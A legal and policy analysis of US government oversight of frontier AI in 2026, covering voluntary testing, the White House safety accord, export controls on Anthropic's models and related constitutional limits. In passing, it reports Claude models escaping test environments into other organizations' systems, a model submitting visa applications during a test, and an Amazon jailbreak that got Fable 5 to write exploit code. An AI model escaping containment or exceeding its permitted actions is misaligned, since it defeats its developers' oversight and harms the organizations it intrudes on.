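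These agreements did not depend on Biden's order, so they did not end when Trump revoked it. They also covered more kinds of danger than section 3 does, and the testers published some of their findings. But the NSA has secret knowledge of real cyber operations that a civilian standards body mostly lacks, so a test built on that knowledge may predict much better what a hostile government could do with a model.

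The agreements are the best evidence that voluntary testing can work, since two leading developers let the government examine their models with no law requiring it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts such partnerships among the existing building blocks of a federal safety system. But the agreements also give companies free expert testing, good relations with the government and an argument against stricter laws. A company with a worse model, or in more of a hurry, might decide that these benefits don't justify taking part.

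### The framework that the administration kept private

On August 3, two days after the order's deadline, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House would discuss the framework with industry the next day and that the official gave no details. The administration declined to make it public.

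Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported some of the contents, including a 30-day review during which the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of all access. It quoted the news site Axios as reporting that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and took this to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government examined it.

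If that phrase covers only the copy in the secure environment, the limit is an ordinary precaution against theft. If it covers every copy, a developer would have to stop using its best model for its own programming and research for up to a month. That would be a heavy burden for a voluntary test, but it would also address a danger that most proposals for AI oversight do not, which is that a company can misuse or lose control of a model it has never released.

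The reported details leave out much that a developer would want to know before it volunteers:

- the score that makes a model a covered frontier model
- which companies have agreed to take part
- what the government does if a test goes badly
- who may become a trusted partner

Fortune found that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did not know whether they could submit their models for review. Some feared that customers would move to closed models that looked "government-approved", in which case a voluntary review could harm developers that were unable to take part.

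There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing its tasks could reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and how it exploits them. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. The order requires a classified benchmarking process, so this secrecy was to be expected.

The case for flexibility is also strong. Officials finished the framework about two months after the order, while the Commerce Department took more than ten months after Biden's order just to propose its reporting rule, which it never adopted. Hacking ability can rise sharply from one model to the next, and officials can change an informal threshold as soon as they agree on a new one.

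Neither argument justifies keeping the procedures secret. Section 3 calls for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework. The administration could publish the steps for submitting a model, the protections for trade secrets and the criteria for choosing partners without revealing any test questions. Keeping these secret favors the large companies that officials invite to meetings. It also makes it hard for Congress or the public to tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

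Federal law discourages this kind of secrecy too. Agencies must publish their general policies and procedures in the Federal Register, with exceptions for classified material. An agency may not use an unpublished policy or procedure against anyone who had no actual notice of it. This could protect a small developer that was not at the August meeting, though a company that attended could hardly claim ignorance. The rule has little effect as long as the framework is truly voluntary, since declining has no legal consequences. It would matter if officials began withholding some benefit from companies because they declined.

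### The White House accord

Trump took up voluntary safety measures again on September 29, at a White House meeting with technology executives. He signed the resulting accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the accord's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but most coverage calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's new name for AI.

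The text fills one page. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they must also ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
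3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks similarly separate the people who take risks, the people who check them and the outside auditors. This guards against a common failure, in which managers ignore a problem their staff have found. However, the auditor examines whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, so a company could pass with weak controls that worked perfectly. The accord also lets the company choose its auditor, and it provides for reports to the board but not to the government or the public.

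The clause about models breaking into other systems was a response to recent events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Section 3 of the June order would not have prevented them, because it covers the weeks before release, and these models escaped while their developers were testing them.

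Industry wrote at least some of the accord's terms. According to press reports cited in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg pitched the accord at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) also traces the idea to the dinner, citing one unnamed source. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord.

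The signers disagreed in public about what they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and described the accord as "morally binding". The companies agreed in the text that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and committed to take the steps whether or not that happens.

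### The task force and its deadlines

The accord had no dates and no official in charge. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that on October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The other leaders were Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office.

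According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force, which had not yet formally met, then told AI companies to report and immediately correct any such rogue behavior. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the industry. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

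That is the language of a regulator, but a task force has only the power over companies that statutes give its members' agencies. A company that failed to report an incident to Trump's task force would risk angering the administration, which can hurt the company, but ignoring the request would not by itself break a federal law.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other incidents,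 while Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The companies agreed to dates in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

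| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance |

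The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor and announced a plan. But hiring an auditor is much easier than passing an audit, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. They will also start before the companies have to settle the minimum standards. The companies agreed only to "aim" for the board meeting.

### The commitments of 2023

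The Biden White House had obtained similar promises three years earlier. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Nvidia joined with a second group in September 2023. Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, only xAI had not made these commitments.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
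|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming before release | Internal monitoring during training and deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside experts test models, and outsiders can report flaws | An external auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Board of directors | No specific role | An independent committee oversees the controls |
| Theft of model weights | Security measures for unreleased weights | Not a separate commitment |
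| Public information | Reports on abilities, limits and risks | No public reports |
| Information for government | Companies share information on managing risks | None in the text; the task force is building a reporting system |
| Dates | None | Added in December 2026 |

The 2023 commitments dealt mainly with the model and what the public should know about it, while the accord deals with the company's internal management. The accord is better in one respect, because a promise to test a model does little good if nobody has the authority to act on the result. But the accord is less open, since outsiders could read and dispute a public report made under the 2023 commitments but can't read an auditor's report to a board committee.

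The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations on substantially the same subjects took effect. Trump did not have to revoke them, since they were promises by companies and not part of an order. Skadden cited them as a point of continuity between the two administrations. Three months after the companies made these promises, though, Biden issued an order requiring reports, and the companies knew when they signed that he was preparing one. The 2026 signers face a president who has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

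### When a company breaks its promise

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. The government probably could not enforce it as a contract either, because the government promises nothing in return and terms such as "robust" are too vague for a judge to identify a breach. The president has other ways to punish a company, including through federal contracts and export controls, but those powers do not depend on the accord.

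The most plausible legal route is consumer protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Under a policy the commission adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

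Applied to the accord, the argument is that a company misleads its customers if it tells the public that an independent auditor checks its safety controls when there is no such auditor. The claim matters because customers rely on it when they decide whether to give the company's AI agents access to their files and accounts. The accord's text supports this argument because it states that the four layers will give "its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology.

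The commission has long used section 5 in this way against companies that broke their own privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Google of using Gmail customers' information for a social network after telling them it would use the information only for email. Google settled, and the following year it paid $22.5 million over claims that it had misled Safari users about tracking. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry code, which is similar to a company falsely claiming to follow the accord.

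One weakness of the theory is that breaking a promise does not prove the promise was deceptive. A company may sincerely intend to hire an auditor and then change its mind. The commission's case is much stronger if the company keeps advertising the commitment after abandoning it. A company that openly withdraws from the accord would be fairly safe from a charge of misleading later customers.

Vague wording also makes commitments hard to enforce. A judge can decide whether an auditor exists, but would struggle to decide whether a company's controls are "robust". The company would call such words ordinary boasting that no reasonable customer takes literally. And if a company says only that it aims to hold a board meeting in January, it could hold none and still truthfully say that it had aimed to.

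The commission would also need a statement by the company itself. The signatures on the accord are good evidence of one, but the December deadlines appeared in a White House statement. Unless a company repeats those dates to its customers, it could argue that it never made them that promise. It might also argue that the accord is political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. The Supreme Court took up a related question about a company's public defense of its labor practices in *Nike v. Kasky* (2003), but dismissed the case without answering it.

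Even a successful case might cost the company little. A first violation usually leads to an order to stop, and the company is fined only if it violates that order. Google's 2012 payment, for example, was for breaking its 2011 settlement. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court made it even harder to obtain money for a first violation by holding that the commission could not use its main route into federal court to recover consumers' losses. But an order can also require outside assessments for years, so a company that broke a voluntary promise to have an auditor could be legally required to have one.

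Private citizens can't sue under section 5, so only the commission can enforce it. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025. Its chairman, Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so he knows the companies' promises well, but he would have to decide whether to sue over an accord that the president presents as an achievement. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws without federal approval.

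The commission is already investigating two of the signers, Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation began in the summer, before the accord existed, so it can't have been prompted by a breach of the accord. A company may leave the accord at any time, but Congress gave the commission the power to ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena that a company ignores.

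## Restricting a model's release: the government's interventions of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any licensing requirement, his Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let foreign nationals use its two newest models. The department used export control law and threatened prosecution. Two weeks later, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the general public simply because the White House had asked it to. Neither step had its legal basis in the order.

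### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The public version, Fable 5, ran with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

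At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered a bank in Toronto, a French student in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone that evening.

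Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Under the statute he cited, a willful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. His stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but he did not describe any evidence for it.

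A jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, prompted the letter. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes conflicting accounts of what followed. David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. But a source close to the company said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

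Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all eight could produce the exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep anything in the Amazon report from foreign attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but officials with the Amazon report could easily check it, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency over the old ones.

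Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026) and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic in the technical dispute, though officials may have had classified evidence.

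Lutnick lifted the restriction in two stages. On June 26 he let a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. The controls still applied to Fable 5, and to Mythos 5 for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

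Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Unlike the promises in the September accord, these came with a penalty for breaking them. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who had represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the ban, quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Lutnick set no criteria for deciding when either has happened.

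### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the letter to Anthropic. In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to give the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

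Lutnick then called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, describes the call as a warning not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies.

OpenAI complied on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it announced a preview limited to a few "trusted partners" whose names the government knew, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI's own tests gave some support for caution. Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself.

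CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Altman told CNBC there was a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Neither the company nor the government has identified a statute behind the request or a penalty for refusing it. OpenAI could legally have gone ahead with its launch.

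### How export law reaches a model on a server

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Most controls appear in published regulations, but the department can also send an "is informed" letter telling a company that it now needs a license for something it could previously export without one. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the method as familiar but says the Anthropic letter is unprecedented in its breadth.

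Under the bureau's rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An export control could therefore apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

It does not settle whether a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control, and the law treats them differently:

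| Object of the control | People affected | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone who could copy them, including foreign employees | Strong, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, because "technology" includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Weak, because the bureau has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

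Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. A hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers and customers never receive them, so the strongest theory justifies only the ban on foreign employees who handle the weights. Under the theory about outputs, the department would have to identify a controlled item that the outputs help someone build or use, and Lutnick identified none in the letter.

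The department's own past statements weaken its case for controlling access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the bureau's power to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the bureau lacked that power. This is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm powers an agency already has.

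The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can use access to copy much of the model's ability this way, access looks more like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the bureau does not treat giving the program to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive, though distilling a model may be easier than copying most older software was. A rule against mass querying would also address distillation without cutting off the French student.

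Lutnick cited two specific powers, and neither fits the ban well. One is a regulation on military intelligence users in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the ban covered foreign persons worldwide. Officials could argue that a spy can open an account from anywhere, and the regulation does cover the risk of diversion. The other is section 4817 of the act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The act directs the government to identify those technologies through an interagency process with public notice and comment. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed that process. Kessler later testified that Lutnick's letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required.

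The government's case is strongest in general terms. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as goods. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws is plainly a dual-use product. But a statute does not grant every power that would serve its purpose. The rules in force in June probably permitted the ban on foreign employees handling the weights but not the ban on customers.

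### Why a court may never decide

Even an unlawful export control can be hard to defeat in court. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets judges set aside an agency's action as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. A company can still bring constitutional claims. It can also argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers, but the test for this is strict. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington required a Chinese textile maker to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that claims of this kind rarely succeed.

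Under this standard, a judge in a case over Fable 5 might think that remote access was probably not an export and still find the question too debatable to call the department's view a clear violation. Doubts about Amazon's evidence would matter even less, because the ordinary way to raise them is unavailable.

Somebody also has to sue and stay in court. Anthropic chose to negotiate. Its main product was offline, it had just filed for a stock market listing, and a lawsuit could have lasted for months. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada that had built its service on Fable 5, did sue on June 23, claiming, among other things, that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access.

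If Legion had continued its case, the government could have argued that it was moot, that is, that nothing remained for a court to decide. The D.C. Circuit dismissed an appeal in an export case on that ground in 2007, after the State Department ended its policy of denying a company's license applications. But Legion would have had a good answer in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), where the Supreme Court refused to dismiss a man's challenge to the No Fly List just because the government had taken him off it, since officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back. Here, Lutnick had expressly kept the option of restoring the license requirement.

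### Whether the voluntary scheme amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the government now controls the release of powerful models in practice, whatever the June order provides. He notes that experts across the political spectrum have described the arrangement the same way. Lawyers at Spencer Fane likewise call the voluntary framework "coercive in practice".

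Conner's argument starts from the premise that a license lets the government decide whether a company may sell a product, when and to whom. The administration made all three decisions in June. It chose which organizations could have Mythos 5, it asked OpenAI to begin with partners the government knew about, and both companies waited for officials before a general release. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

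The next premise is that refusing hurts a company. Anthropic lost its newest models for 18 days. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores the process in the June order. This answer is the best evidence for Conner's view, because the official who administers export controls was presenting them as the reason to join a voluntary scheme.

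Conner infers that developers comply because they fear the same treatment. Only two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI accepted limits it openly disliked. He therefore concludes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only".

The administration rejects this conclusion. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order's language against mandatory licensing. This reply describes the order's requirements correctly, but it does not address Conner's point about what happens to a company that declines, and it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's use of the word "approve".

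A better defense is that the Fable 5 ban resembled a product recall. Anthropic had let the government test the model before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. The department acted three days after launch in response to a report of a particular flaw, so it was not punishing Anthropic for releasing a model without permission. Food companies also face recalls without needing a license for each new recipe. The inference about OpenAI's motives is also uncertain, because its talks with the government began before the ban and it may have wanted good relations for other reasons.

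The government was also inconsistent. On June 22, while Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model whose abilities rivaled those of Mythos, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found no comparable pressure from officials. A working license system would have treated similar models alike. The inconsistency is a reason not to call the interventions a system, but it hardly reassures developers. An applicant for a real license knows what it must prove and gets some protection once it has the license. Anthropic's prelaunch testing gave it no such standard to meet and no protection afterward.

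Conner's premises support a narrower conclusion than the one in his title. The narrower conclusion is that in the summer of 2026, a company with a model as good at hacking as Mythos could not safely release it against the government's wishes. Two episodes in one month do not establish a standing requirement for all frontier models, and because the August framework is secret, outsiders can't tell which models it covers. The secrecy also makes Conner's worry about favoritism hard to dismiss. He points out that officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee without the public knowing.

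Anthropic supports a power to block dangerous releases, but it objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that such a power should come from a statute and be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Could a president require a license for every frontier model?

Suppose a president ordered that nobody may release a frontier model to anyone, at home or abroad, without a Commerce Department license. The order would need legal authority. Apart from the Defense Production Act, the main candidates are export control law, emergency economic powers and the Constitution.

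**Export controls.** The 2018 act is the most promising legal basis because it expressly provides for licenses. The Commerce Department could replace private letters with a published rule covering all models above some threshold of ability. The Biden administration set a precedent for weights in January 2025, when it issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. A new rule on weights would probably survive in court.

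A rule on release would be hard to base on the statute, which covers exports. If a company offered a model only to American citizens and permanent residents, there would be no export to license. The Fable 5 ban cut off Americans only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreigners. A company that checked passports could have kept its American customers, so the government's power to stop a domestic release would shrink as identity checks improved. Congress also directed the government in the act to use export controls "only to the extent necessary" for stated aims of national security and foreign policy, which is hard to reconcile with controlling sales within the country.

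Open-weight models fall into another gap in the export rules, which generally do not cover software and technology published for anyone to use. A developer might therefore need a license to offer a model through a website it can monitor and switch off, but not to publish the weights irrevocably. The department could close this gap by amending its rules, as it did in 2020 for computer files used to make guns, but doing so would raise the free speech problem most acutely.

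**Emergency powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise" to regulate or prohibit many kinds of transactions. *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the tariff decision of February 2026, is a limited obstacle here. The Court held that a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them, but the act mentions licenses and prohibitions as well as regulation. A president could probably use it to stop a named foreign military laboratory from buying access to American models.

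A universal license would also have trouble meeting the act's requirements for a foreign connection. The emergency must concern a threat that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States, and the act's peacetime powers over property apply only where a foreign country or national has an interest in the property. An American company's sale of its own model to an American hospital meets neither condition in any ordinary sense. The government might point to the company's foreign shareholders or to foreign hackers, but by that reasoning almost every sale in the country would qualify. All six justices in the *Learning Resources* majority refused to find a vast power in two general words, and they would have similar reasons to reject a licensing power this broad.

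The act also forbids the president to regulate "informational materials", even indirectly. When Trump tried to use the act against the video app TikTok in 2020, two federal judges blocked the restrictions partly on that ground. Congress eventually passed a statute on TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. A chatbot's answers are arguably informational materials too, as Legion argued in its complaint.

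**The president's own powers.** Without a statute, the president would have to rely on the powers of the commander in chief and over foreign affairs. The steel seizure case comes close to ruling this out, since the Supreme Court held that Truman could not take over private mills even in wartime. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, including the sale of software, and Congress has used it to create a licensing system for exports but none for domestic releases of AI. A court might treat the lack of a domestic system as silence, which would put the order in Jackson's "zone of twilight", or it might conclude that Congress chose to leave domestic releases unregulated. Either way, the president would have little legal support. Presidents have no long practice of licensing software sales with Congress's quiet acceptance, as they had with public land in *Midwest Oil*.

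Judges are reluctant to second-guess a president during an actual attack, so an emergency measure restricting a single model for a few days would stand a better chance in court than a permanent license requirement for a whole industry. A president very likely cannot impose the permanent requirement. The closest alternative is to require licenses for foreign access and rely on companies' inability to separate foreign users from domestic ones, but that depends on treating access as an export, which is the weakest part of the Fable 5 letter.

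### Prior restraint

Even a license authorized by statute would be subject to the First Amendment. Courts presume that prior restraints, government measures that stop speech before it happens rather than punish it afterward, are invalid. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claims about national security.

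The closest precedents for AI come from the 1990s, when the government used export controls to restrict encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and officials told him he needed a license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the government was requiring a license for speech. They found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not review their decisions.

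Lutnick's letter had all three defects. It contained no criteria for getting a license, it applied "until further notice", and Congress has removed most ways to challenge it in court. If *Bernstein* governed hosted models, the ban on customers would very likely have been unconstitutional.

But *Bernstein* is a weak authority. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. It stressed that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and that national security can justify some limits on those functions. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial judge in Washington had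 upheld the government's refusal to let an engineer export a disk of encryption code.

A model also differs from Bernstein's program because people read source code, but nobody reads billions of numerical weights to learn what their author thinks. A model's outputs are in ordinary language, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Users may have a stronger claim, since the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information.

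A court that followed *Junger* would probably ask whether the restriction served an important interest without limiting much more speech than necessary. A short ban on a model's hacking functions, based on evidence that the model gave attackers something new, could pass that test. A license requirement for every use of every frontier model would cover medical questions, translation and poetry as well as hacking, and would be much harder to justify. A license that depended on the political views in a model's answers would almost certainly fail.

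Informal pressure can violate the First Amendment too. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors were formally free to ignore the lists, but the Supreme Court treated the arrangement as a prior restraint because the threat behind it was plain. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them in order to suppress speech.

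A challenge to the GPT-5.6 request would depend on which of these the officials had done. Lutnick's reported warning to Altman, so soon after his letter to Anthropic, suggests coercion, and Kessler's testimony makes the implied threat easier to prove. The case would still need proof that officials were targeting speech rather than a tool for breaking into computers. It would also need a plaintiff, and OpenAI describes the delay as voluntary.

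## Conditions on government contracts

A government can require things as a customer that it could not require as a regulator. No company has a right to a government contract, and one that dislikes the terms can sell to somebody else. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court compared the government to a private business, which may choose its suppliers and set the terms of its purchases. If a company accepts the terms and then breaks them, the government can stop paying and end the contract. Such a contract therefore binds an AI company more firmly than volunteering for testing under Executive Order 14409 does.

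The government spends public money under rules that Congress wrote, and the Constitution still applies when it buys something. Courts also look at how far a contract condition reaches. For example, a government hospital may require the chatbot it buys to give accurate answers, but if it required the developer to change the chatbot for every other customer, it would be using its budget to regulate an industry.

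### The link to economy and efficiency

Presidents usually base contract conditions on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The act lets the president "prescribe policies and directives" to carry out its purpose, which is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services. Courts have disagreed for decades about how much power this gives the president.

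*AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) gives the most generous reading of the president's power over contracts. To slow inflation, President Carter had ordered companies with federal contracts above $5 million to certify that they followed his wage and price standards. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order, even though agencies might sometimes have to turn away the lowest bidder. It found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the standards and economical purchasing, because the government would eventually pay less if contractors held down wages and prices. The court added that it was not giving the president a "blank check".

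In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court struck down President Clinton's order barring agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Clinton had argued that such companies were less reliable suppliers. The court did not need to decide whether that link was close enough, because federal labor law leaves employers free to hire permanent replacements, and a president can't use contracts to take away a choice that another statute protects.

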